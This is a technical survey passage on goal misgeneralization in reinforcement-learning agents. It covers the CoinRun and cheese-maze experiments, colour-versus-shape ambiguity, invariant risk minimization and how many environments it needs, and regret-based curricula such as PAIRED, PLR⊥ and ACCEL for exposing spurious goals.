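The results also disagree when compared by number of levels rather than by percentage. In Cheese in the Corner, 200 million steps of training used about 1.5 million mazes, so 1% was about 15,000 mazes from the distinguishing generator. That is over seven times the 2,000 random-coin levels in CoinRun, yet the mouse still learned to go to the corner. The difference in training is smaller than these counts suggest, because the CoinRun agents could play each level many times. Even so, neither 2% nor 2,000 levels is a safe rule for another task. In the open grid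 used by Elliott and colleagues, the mouse kept heading for the corner for a long stretch of training even with the cheese moved in 60% of the levels.

### The number of levels is a different matter

Earlier research mostly measured variety by the number of levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on a practically unlimited supply, all for the same number of steps. Their smaller network completed 67% of new levels after training on 100 levels and 90% after training on the unlimited supply. A larger network also completed 67% after training on 100 levels, but it reached 96% with 4,000 levels and 98% with the unlimited supply. In a separate maze game, the larger network, with a memory added, needed 64,000 levels to reach 98%. The number of levels needed therefore varied with the network and the game, even when only skill was measured.

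These scores don't show which goal the CoinRun agents had learned, because the coin was at the far right in the test levels too. An agent that ran skilfully to the right would have scored just as highly as one whose goal was to reach the coin.

*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) proposed a "diversity hypothesis" about how variety in training affects interpretable features, which are parts of a network's internal activity that a person can recognize as responding to something definite, such as an enemy or a coin. According to the hypothesis, these features tend to appear at a given level of detail, such as that of whole objects, if the training environment varies enough at that level, and tend not to appear otherwise. For example, CoinRun randomizes the arrangement of objects, and the features that the researchers could interpret were those that detected objects.

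To test this, they trained two networks at each of seven level counts, and two of the researchers judged eight features in each network. They rated an average of 20% of the features interpretable after training on 100 levels, 14% after 1,000, 68% after 10,000 and 84% after 100,000. The judges could partly guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. The article calls the hypothesis "highly unproven".

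The hypothesis is about features, not goals, and later experiments show that a network with a recognizable coin detector does not necessarily go after coins. When other researchers moved the coin, the network published with the article ran past it, as the other networks did. Training on far more levels did not help either. Shah and colleagues had almost 100 million levels available for training, and their agent still typically ignored the coin in the test if it had always been at the end in training. The mice in Cheese in the Corner met new mazes throughout training but still went to the corner when too few of those mazes were distinguishing.

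These later results fit the same pattern. The agents learned to handle the features that CoinRun varied, which did not include the coin's position relative to the end of the level.

The number of levels may still matter even when some of them are distinguishing. If 2% of 100 levels are distinguishing, that is only two levels, and an agent might memorize what to do in them. None of these experiments varied the share and the number of levels together.

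## Which features have to vary, and how many environments does that take?

In the experiments so far, the researchers moved the coin or the cheese because they already knew what the agent might follow instead. A designer who doesn't know this has to guess, and there may be many candidates. The agent could learn to rely on anything that accompanies the reward throughout training, such as a place, a direction, a colour or the number of steps since the start.

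The bias towards simple goals might help in choosing which features to vary. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a post that summarizes a discussion at a summer school, suggests that the bias arises because a simpler goal takes fewer parameters to specify, so more settings of the network should produce it, and training is more likely to reach one of them. The post presents this explanation as an untested guess. The bias is also hard to use as a guide, because what is simple for a network may not look simple to a person.

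### The yellow line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so the agent couldn't succeed by always going to the same position. They then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). Training didn't separate the two features, because the target was always both yellow and a line, so this result is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to pursue lines.

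Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found it only roughly right that the agent had learned to follow colour. They first noticed that the original comparison was flawed, because the game shrinks each picture before passing it to the agent, which made the line invisible about 50% of the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. They drew new objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes. This let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

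The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the network's starting parameters and the training levels. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before, but several equally competent agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. If the agents had been looking only for yellow, a green line should have been no more attractive than a red one.

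The explanation is that the network receives the picture as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the red channel will hardly notice a green line, but it can still find a yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect both, and may then choose between them by shape. The channel an agent comes to rely on is arbitrary, and retraining with another seed can change it.

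To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. About as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line, less than the researchers had expected. So the colour channel explains much of the behaviour but not all. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing one agent is therefore an unreliable way to predict what another agent trained the same way will pursue.

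An agent's surroundings also affect which features it relies on. Brown and Young, whose agents mostly relied on shape, scored each feature by how strongly it attracted the agents. Black, the colour of the maze walls, scored lowest of the colours, and agents trained on black objects relied on shape rather than colour.

It is therefore easy to vary the wrong feature. Suppose a designer wants an agent to go to lines, and tries to separate shape from colour by adding levels with a red line and a yellow gem and rewarding only the line. The red line also contains less green than the gem, so the agent could succeed in every level, old and new, by going to the object with the least green. It would then choose a red gem over a yellow line. To rule this out, the designer would also need levels in which the line contains more green than the gem.

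### When the spurious goal is a useful step

In Langosco's original Keys and Chests game, the agent went on collecting keys even when it could not use them all. Keys pose a different difficulty from colour and position in the earlier mazes, which were irrelevant to the intended goal, because an agent needs keys to open chests. Langosco and colleagues call collecting keys an instrumental goal, meaning that it is useful only as a means to another goal.

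A designer can't make keys irrelevant without changing the game, but can vary how many keys are useful. With $k$ keys and $n$ chests, the agent can use at most $\min(k,n)$ keys. When $k\le n$, "collect every key" and "collect the keys you need" lead to the same behaviour. Only levels with more keys than chests separate the two goals, so varying the numbers from 1 key and 2 chests to 10 keys and 20 chests would not be enough.

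The overlap also makes such a goal hard to specify. The agent does open chests, so "collect keys" alone does not describe its goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could measure return on the spurious goal directly in their two cheese games. In their version of Keys and Chests, they found the goal difficult to define, so they counted surplus keys instead.

### Three features that coincide

A small example shows which levels distinguish between different goals. Suppose that in ordinary levels the coin and the end wall are both at the rightmost position. The agent can pass through the wall, so other levels can put the wall elsewhere. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent goes to one place in each level, stops there, and gets a reward of 1 if the coin is there. The table gives the reward for three agents with different goals.

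| Arrangement of the level | Agent seeks the coin | Agent seeks the wall | Agent goes as far right as it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin elsewhere, wall at the right-hand end | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin and wall together, away from the end | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin at the right-hand end, wall elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three apart | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any two of the three middle arrangements are enough to make each pair of goals earn different rewards in at least one arrangement. But a designer who wants the agent to pursue the coin doesn't need to separate the wall from the right-hand end, because levels with only the coin moved penalize both spurious goals.

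Levels with all three apart also penalize them. In these levels, the three agents go to three different places, so an observer can tell which goal an agent has, even though two of the agents earn the same reward.

Moving the wall in some levels and the right-hand end in others would not rule out every spurious goal. Each simple spurious goal would fail in some levels, but an agent that goes wherever two of the three features meet would find the coin in both kinds of level. That agent would miss the coin when it lies alone in the middle.

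To see how far this can go, suppose the agent gives $c$ points to a place with the coin, $w$ to one with the wall and $r$ to the rightmost position, and heads for the highest total. Moving the right-hand end away from the coin and wall requires only

$$c+w>r,$$

and moving the wall away from the other two requires only $c+r>w$. An agent with $w=r=1$ and $c=0.01$ satisfies both, so it barely needs the coin. Moving the coin away from both requires

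$$c>w+r,$$

which forces the coin to outweigh everything else together. With three spurious features worth 1 point each, moving them away one at a time does not require the coin at all, since the two that stay behind always outvote the one that left. An agent that ignored the coin would get full reward.

Two features that always move together are a harder case. If the coin is always beside the wall, wherever the designer puts the pair, then $c$ and $w$ only ever appear as the sum $c+w$. An agent that gives 1 point to the coin and none to the wall behaves exactly like one that gives none to the coin and 1 to the wall. (If the wall and the right-hand end always move together, that does no harm in training, as long as the coin moves away from both.)

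*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that how much a learner can be taught about a reward function depends on how features differ between the possible paths through an environment. If two features never differ in an environment, even unlimited feedback there cannot show how much each contributes to the reward, and the learner may go wrong in an environment where they do differ.

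Some of the features that appear with an object are properties of the object itself. Moving a coin around the level separates it from the wall but not from its colour. This is why the yellow line was ambiguous even though its position was random.

### How many environments a learner needs

The example has only two spurious features, and the designer could move each at will. Research on classifiers, which learn to label inputs, deals with many spurious features that nobody can list. In this research, an "environment" usually means a whole source of data, such as photographs taken in one country, so it corresponds to a way of generating levels rather than to one level.

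*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of its training pictures show cows on grass and camels in deserts, so it learns to label by landscape and fails on cows at the beach. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong in both but varies, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Mixing the pictures together loses this difference. The paper's method, IRM, keeps the sources separate and looks for features whose link to the label is the same in all of them.

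Formally, let $\Phi$ turn an input into features, let $w$ be a classifier that works on those features, and let $R^e$ be the average error cost in environment $e$. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The condition means that no environment, taken by itself, would prefer a different classifier on the same features.

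A numerical example from the paper shows why this can help. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The target $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is 1 whatever $\sigma^2$ is, but the best coefficient for $X_2$ alone is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$, which is about 0.952 in an environment where $\sigma^2=10$ and 0.976 in one where $\sigma^2=20$. That small change shows that $X_2$ is the unstable feature. Ordinary training on both features gives $X_2$ over 90% of the weight in either environment, because it is the better predictor.

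*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests IRM on text, stresses that the method works only if the spurious correlations vary across the training environments. If the coin is at the right-hand end in every environment, the right-hand end is as stable a feature as the coin, and IRM provides no basis for dropping it.

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee that requires about $d-r+d/r$ environments, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is the number that the representation keeps. With 100 input dimensions and 10 kept, that is about 100 environments. They thought this number was pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments.

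Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found an exact threshold for a simple linear model. If there are more environments than spurious dimensions, the best IRM solution uses only the stable features. Otherwise, a solution that also uses spurious features meets IRM's invariance condition and has a lower training error, so IRM selects it.

The proof works much like the mixed goal in the coin example. No single spurious feature need be stable, but a weighted combination of them may be. Let $\mu_e$ be the vector of average spurious features for one label in environment $e$, and let $\sigma_e^2$ be their variance. A combination with weights $p$ looks stable if

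$$p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

with the same constant $\tilde\mu$ throughout. Each environment adds one equation, and each spurious dimension adds one weight to choose. With 50 spurious dimensions and 50 environments, such a combination generally exists. A fifty-first environment generally rules it out.

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small examples. In one with two features, two environments leave two candidates for the stable set, either the first feature alone or both together. Adding a third environment leaves only the first feature.

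The results are worse for non-linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that matches the ideal one on nearly all the training data but relies on the spurious features in environments unlike those in training. If the spurious correlations reverse there, it gets almost everything wrong. It is still nearly optimal under the practical version of IRM's objective. The result shows that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it. Ruling it out requires training environments that roughly cover the whole range of possibilities, and with those, ordinary training should do about as well as IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds a simple case in which two predictors are both stable and IRM selects the one that generalizes worse.

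Later work showed that the number of environments needed depends on the method as well as the problem. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) studied a related linear model in which ordinary training and IRM can still fail unless environments outnumber the spurious dimensions. Their own algorithm needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions. It splits the environments into small groups. Using the first group, it keeps as many dimensions as it can whose spread is the same in every environment in the group, and discards the rest. It then repeats this on the remaining dimensions with a new group each time. A spurious combination that happens to look stable in one group is unlikely to look stable in the next. If each round halved the spurious dimensions, 1,000 of them would take about 10 rounds. The guarantee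 assumes unlimited data from each environment and spurious features that vary partly at random.

The designer's task can be easier than these counts suggest. The threshold in Rosenfeld's model assumes that the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, which excludes an environment where the spurious features carry no information. A designer who could build such an environment could train on it alone, because the best predictor there would ignore the spurious features. Placing the coin at random, independently of everything else, is an attempt to build one. The large counts apply to designers who have to use whatever variation they find, or who have overlooked a feature.

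### When the environments come at random

Some theoretical work doesn't require a list of features. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) ask how many randomly drawn environments (which they call domains) a learner must see before it performs acceptably on nearly all others from the same source. They assume only that some available predictor performs acceptably on every environment.

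The answer depends on a number called the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of domains such that, for every way of dividing the set in two, some predictor does well on one part and badly on the other. If the dimension is $D$ and the learner trains on $n$ domains, then with high probability the share of new domains on which it does badly is at most about $D/n$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving that share therefore takes roughly twice as many domains. If all the domains are similar enough, $D$ is 1, even for a complex set of predictors.

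The learner has to minimize its worst error across the training domains, not its average error. Dwork and colleagues compare a predictor that is wrong 30% of the time in every domain with one that is never wrong in half the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. The second has the lower average error, 25%, so ordinary training favours it, although it is useless in half the domains.

This guarantee covers only new domains from the same source. If the coin is in the same place in all of them, the theorem does not cover domains where it is elsewhere.

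Adding domains has other limits. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) finds that a learner needs fewer examples from each domain as the number of domains grows, but never fewer than a fixed minimum. Adding more domains cannot make up for having fewer than that. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that each added domain shrinks the set of features that are stable across all of them. A learner that relies only on those features may then discard others that are useful in many domains but not all.

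### Choosing environments to expose a goal

Well-chosen environments can replace a larger number of random ones. Amin and Singh (2016) studied inverse reinforcement learning in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In this setting, the agent already has a goal, and an observer who tries to infer it from the agent's optimal behaviour faces the same ambiguity.

They divide the ambiguity into two kinds. The first is harmless because it doesn't affect the agent's choices in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In one of their grid mazes, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square on the path, y, is slightly rewarding too. Rearranging the walls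 shows that y does matter. Another arrangement shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

If the observer can build any environment on a fixed set of $d$ states, the number of environments needed to find every reward to within $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. The procedure is a knockout tournament followed by a series of bets:

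1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose within each pair. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the candidates for the best state.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until they bracket the point where the agent would be indifferent, which gives the state's value.

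For 1,000 states and a precision of one part in a thousand, that takes roughly 30 environments.

Few observers have such freedom. For an observer limited to a given set of environments, Amin and Singh propose choosing at each step the environment guaranteed to rule out the most candidate reward functions. This does nearly as well as the best possible plan and needs only a logarithmic factor more environments. They tested the setting on 10-by-10 mazes where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1. With a single maze, even the best of many variants of a standard method left an error above 5 on at least one square.

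*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a theorem that no amount of data from one fixed environment can identify the reward completely. The data cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping, which adds to the reward in some places and takes the same value back later. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two environments can be enough to resolve this, if the effects of actions differ sufficiently between them. That is far fewer than 30, probably because the agents in this setting are not strictly optimal. They take better actions more often, so the frequencies show how much they prefer one action to another, whereas an optimal agent's choices show only which one it prefers. The paper also gives what it describes as the first algorithms for choosing such environments with a guarantee on the number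 of demonstrations.

A designer could use the same idea after training, by testing the agent in levels where the most likely goals would lead to different behaviour. The designer would still need a list of candidate goals, or at least a set of features broad enough to include the one the agent follows. For example, an observer who had described objects only by colour and shape would have missed the green channel.

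### What an agent must know to cope with every change

If a designer varied everything, the agent would in one sense have to learn what really produces the reward. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Such a model predicts the effects of interventions as well as which things tend to occur together.

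The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. A random draw decides which of two interventions applies, such as forcing a variable to one value or another, and the two call for different decisions. As the odds shift from one intervention to the other, the best decision switches at some point. The odds at which the agent switches depend on the probabilities linking the variables, so enough of these switching points reveal the whole causal structure that bears on the agent's success. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the recovered model is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

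Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and its decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its success. Diagnosis from given symptoms meets the second condition, but CoinRun and the mazes do not, because each move changes what comes next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly proves that agents that can achieve many different goals in one environment must have a model of how their actions change it, though not necessarily of what causes what among things that happen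 at the same moment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to environments that are partly hidden or random.

None of these theorems determines what an agent pursues, because they all concern what it knows. Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model of an environment is enough to find good decisions for any objective defined on it. The model that helps one agent reach the coin under every rearrangement of the level would help another reach the wall. An agent that successfully pursued the wall under all those changes would also need an accurate model of whatever affects reaching the wall, and it could still know where the coin was.

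## Can an adaptive curriculum find the rare environments that matter?

Under domain randomization, the designer's level generator determines the share of distinguishing levels, and the experiments so far suggest no safe share to aim for. An adaptive curriculum can change that share while the agent trains. If an algorithm keeps returning the agent to levels where it does much worse than it could have, a mouse that runs to an empty corner should soon be training mostly in mazes where the corner is empty.

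### Regret and spurious goals

For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, with $R$ as the intended goal, regret is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta),$$

the best return that any policy could expect in that level minus the return that this policy can expect.

Suppose a mouse always runs to the top left corner and stays there. If the cheese is in that corner, ten steps away, the mouse gets a return of about 0.99, the best possible, so its regret is zero. If the cheese is ten steps away in another direction, the mouse gets nothing and its regret is about 0.99. If walls cut the cheese off completely, the mouse also gets nothing, but no other policy would do better, so its regret is zero.

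An algorithm that looked for low returns would rate a maze with walled-off cheese as highly as one with an empty corner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, in most settings about 80% of the mazes the algorithm stored for training had unreachable cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes. The mice trained this way did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

By definition, a policy that is optimal for the spurious goal has zero regret in any non-distinguishing level, while in any $C$-distinguishing level at least one such policy has regret above $C$. A skilled agent with a spurious goal therefore has high regret only where pursuing that goal reduces its reward. An unskilled agent can have high regret anywhere, so high regret early in training may only mean that the mouse has not learned to get round walls.

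Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. The alternative is minimax expected regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Here $\Lambda$ is any probability distribution over levels, and $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the policy's average regret under it. For each policy, an imagined adversary picks the distribution that maximises this average. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the levels with the highest regret. The objective therefore favours the policy whose highest regret on any level is lowest.

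Maximising average score and minimising maximum regret can favour different policies. Suppose there are five levels, each with a best possible score of 100. One policy scores 75 in all of them, while another scores 100 in four and 0 in the fifth. The second policy has the higher average, 80 against 75, but its maximum regret is 100, compared with 25 for the first. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap between success and failure is larger than the differences in score among successes and among failures.

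### Why a perfect adversary rules out the wrong goal

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues applies this to goal misgeneralization. Suppose that training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. Its return in deployment is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-\varepsilon.$$

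The proof uses the fact that the agent can see which level it is in. One policy can therefore behave optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If a policy's worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$, its average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ under any distribution of levels, including the deployment distribution. Regret is the shortfall in return, so the policy's average return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal.

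The result does not depend on $\alpha$, the share of distinguishing levels in training. In the earlier example with $\varepsilon=0.05$, Theorem 1 allowed a mouse that lost more than 0.72 on average in deployment, but Theorem 2 limits the loss to 0.05. The guarantee also excludes the mouse that runs to the corner in only one in six of the distinguishing mazes. That mouse does well on average, but the adversary can choose the mazes in which it fails.

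Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every possible distribution must be within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case regret. So a designer who wants protection against every change in the mix of levels is in effect asking to minimise worst-case regret. If the adversary falls short of the highest possible regret by at most $\eta$, the guarantee only loosens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\eta$.

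But the adversary can only choose levels that the designer's environment allows, so "any distribution" means any distribution over those levels. If none of them has the cheese away from the corner, a mouse that runs to the corner has no regret for the adversary to find. The reward must also be correct in whatever levels the adversary selects.

### Building levels with an adversary

No algorithm can check every possible maze for the one with the highest regret, so practical methods approximate the search. The field is known as unsupervised environment design, and its original regret-based method is PAIRED, by Dennis and colleagues. It trains three networks together: the agent that the designer cares about (the protagonist), a second agent (the antagonist), and an adversary that builds levels. Each round has four steps:

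1. The adversary builds a level by placing the agent, the goal and the obstacles one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training updates the protagonist to reduce this difference, and the antagonist and the adversary to increase it.

The adversary is rewarded for building levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. It gets nothing for an impossible level, because both agents fail, or for a level that the protagonist has mastered. If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary gets the most reward for the easiest level that only the antagonist can solve. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder levels, which produces a curriculum without anyone designing one.

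Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret if none of the three networks can gain by changing its behaviour alone (a Nash equilibrium) and the antagonist and adversary cannot gain by changing theirs together. They also tested agents on hand-designed mazes that were nothing like random scatterings of blocks. Agents trained with PAIRED solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained with domain randomization solved neither.

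These tests measured skill. PAIRED may miss spurious goals, because its estimate of regret depends on how well the antagonist does. If both agents had learned to run to the corner, both would fail when the cheese was elsewhere. The estimated regret in those mazes, which should reveal the spurious goal, would then be zero until the antagonist happened to reach the cheese.

### Sample, score, keep, replay

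A simpler approach is to generate levels at random and keep the useful ones. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, developed a version called robust prioritized level replay, or PLR⊥. In the form that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Sample: draw 256 new levels from the training distribution.
2. Score: let the agent play them without learning from them, and estimate its regret in each.
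3. Keep: store the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer of 4,096, pushing out levels with lower ones.
4. Replay: in other rounds, draw levels from the buffer, train the agent on them and update their estimates.

On average there were two sampling rounds for every training round. When drawing levels from the buffer, the algorithm mostly favours high regret, but it also gives some weight to levels that it has not scored recently, since the agent may have improved in the meantime. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the formula as

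$$P_{\text{replay}}=(1-\rho)\,P_S+\rho\,P_C,$$

where $P_S$ depends on estimated regret and $P_C$ on the age of the estimate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.1.

It may seem wasteful that the agent learns nothing from the newly sampled levels. An earlier version of the method did train on them, and Jiang and colleagues show why this weakens the guarantee. If the agent trains on replayed levels with probability $p$ and on random levels otherwise, its worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the lowest achievable by up to

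$$2\,(B^+-B^-)\,(1-p),$$

where $B^-$ and $B^+$ are the lowest and highest possible returns. For returns between 0 and 1 and $p=0.5$, this comes to 1, so the guarantee is empty. Training only on replayed levels removes the term. In the cheese maze, most random levels have the cheese in the corner, so training on them would keep rewarding the habit that the replayed levels are supposed to break.

### Editing the levels that work

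PLR⊥ can replay a rare level but can't create similar ones. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, by Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), introduces a method called ACCEL that can. After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few small random changes to the level, such as adding or removing a wall. The agent then plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL adds the level to the buffer only if its estimated regret is high.

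ACCEL assumes that small edits to a level usually change its regret only a little, so editing one high-regret level can produce many others. In the original experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms and built up complicated mazes. Its agents solved nearly all the test mazes, while agents trained with the next best method, PLR⊥, solved fewer than 80%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 12 changes to each edited level. In their main experiments, they limited the changes so that an ordinary level could not become a distinguishing one. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, an edit could change a wall or the mouse's starting place but could not move the cheese. ACCEL could therefore multiply the distinguishing levels it found, but the first had to come from the training distribution.

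A rough calculation from their settings shows why this ability matters. If 1% of sampled mazes are distinguishing, the two sampling rounds before each training round contain about five of them. If the mouse is running to the corner, those mazes should score high and stay in the buffer, and they could fill it in about 800 of the 6,100 training rounds. If only 0.001% are distinguishing, PLR⊥ would sample about 31 in the entire run, less than 1% of the buffer's capacity. ACCEL samples half as often, so it would sample about 16. But it also edits 256 levels after every training round, so once a distinguishing maze is in the buffer, ACCEL can produce many variations of it.

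### Two ways to estimate regret

All these methods need an estimate of the best return possible in a level, which in most tasks nobody knows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimators. The max-latest estimator uses only what the agent has done:

$$\hat G_{\text{max-latest}}=\hat V_{\max}(\theta)-\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta),$$

which is the highest return that the agent has ever achieved in this level minus its average return there now. The oracle-latest estimator replaces the first term with the true optimum.

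The true optimal return is easy to calculate in the two cheese games. It is $\gamma^{\,d-1}$, where $d$ is the number of steps in the shortest path to the cheese and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For each level of Keys and Chests, the program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Few realistic tasks would allow such a calculation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included it to simulate a better estimator than anyone has in practice.

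The max-latest estimator depends on luck. If the mouse once reached the cheese in a particular maze and now usually misses it, the estimate is high, as it should be. If the mouse has never reached the cheese there, the maximum and latest returns are both zero, so the estimate is zero, just as it would be if the cheese were walled off.

### What the adaptive methods achieved

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran PLR⊥ and ACCEL with both estimators in their three maze games, and gave each method the same amount of training as domain randomization. In Cheese in the Corner, all four combinations were robust when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, and some stayed robust at smaller shares. Mice trained with domain randomization still went to the corner at 1%.

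ACCEL with the true optimum was the strongest combination and was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. PLR⊥ with the max-latest estimator was generally the weakest of the adaptive methods. With most combinations, the agent again pursued the spurious goal when the share fell below some threshold.

To check that the curriculum was responsible, the team recorded how often each method trained the agent on distinguishing levels. With one exception, the adaptive methods used these levels more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution. The methods still used them less as they became rarer, whereas a perfect adversary would have found them however rare they were.

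Several further experiments support this explanation. Adding input channels for the dish had made domain randomization much less robust, but the adaptive methods performed about as well as before and selected distinguishing levels at the same rate. The extra channels seem to have changed which goal was easier for the network to learn without making it harder to detect the levels in which that goal failed. When the cheese moved only within a region near the corner, the adaptive methods also increased the proportion of these levels, and in some cases this was enough for the mouse to find cheese anywhere in the maze.

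Scoring new levels required extra play, which roughly doubled the running time in the two cheese games, from about 40 to 80 minutes. Using the extra time for domain randomization would have achieved less. At shares below 0.1%, even extended domain randomization runs in Cheese on a Dish gave less protection than most of the adaptive methods gave within 200 million steps.

Some of the mice trained with adaptive methods still missed the cheese on particular squares, although the more advanced methods tended to leave fewer such squares.

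### When the estimate misleads the curriculum

The exception was Keys and Chests with the max-latest estimator, where the curriculum did not favour distinguishing levels and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues say this happens because high returns are hard to get by chance. A distinguishing level in this game has ten keys but only three chests, so an agent that wanders around collecting keys will rarely open all three. Suppose it has never opened more than one chest in such a level and now opens one on average. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2, but its estimated regret is 0. In an ordinary level, with ten chests and three keys, the same agent may once have opened three chests and now open two on average. Its estimated regret there is 1, so the ordinary level enters the buffer and the distinguishing one doesn't.

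ACCEL then makes the error worse, because it fills the buffer with variations of the level that the estimate wrongly favoured. PLR⊥ was less affected by the same bias, probably because it can't create these variations. Domain randomization uses no estimate, so it still trains on distinguishing levels as often as they occur. When it used the true optimum instead of an estimate, ACCEL was robust in this game too, which suggests that the problem came from the estimate rather than the editing.

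Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest estimating the best return with a separate policy, as in PAIRED, or with help from a critic. Either might work better than using the agent's own record, but only if it found successes that the agent had missed.

### Starting with no distinguishing levels

In the experiments described so far, the training distribution always included at least a few distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried including none ($\alpha=0$), and compared versions of ACCEL that allowed different kinds of edits.

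The version from the main experiments could not move the cheese, so it could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Two others could randomize the cheese's position, but only with probability $\alpha$, so they never did when $\alpha$ was zero. A fourth version ended every series of edits by moving the cheese to a random place (or, in Keys and Chests, by flipping a coin to decide whether keys or chests would be scarce). This version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels regardless of what the training distribution contained, under both estimators, and it could prevent goal misgeneralization even at $\alpha=0$.

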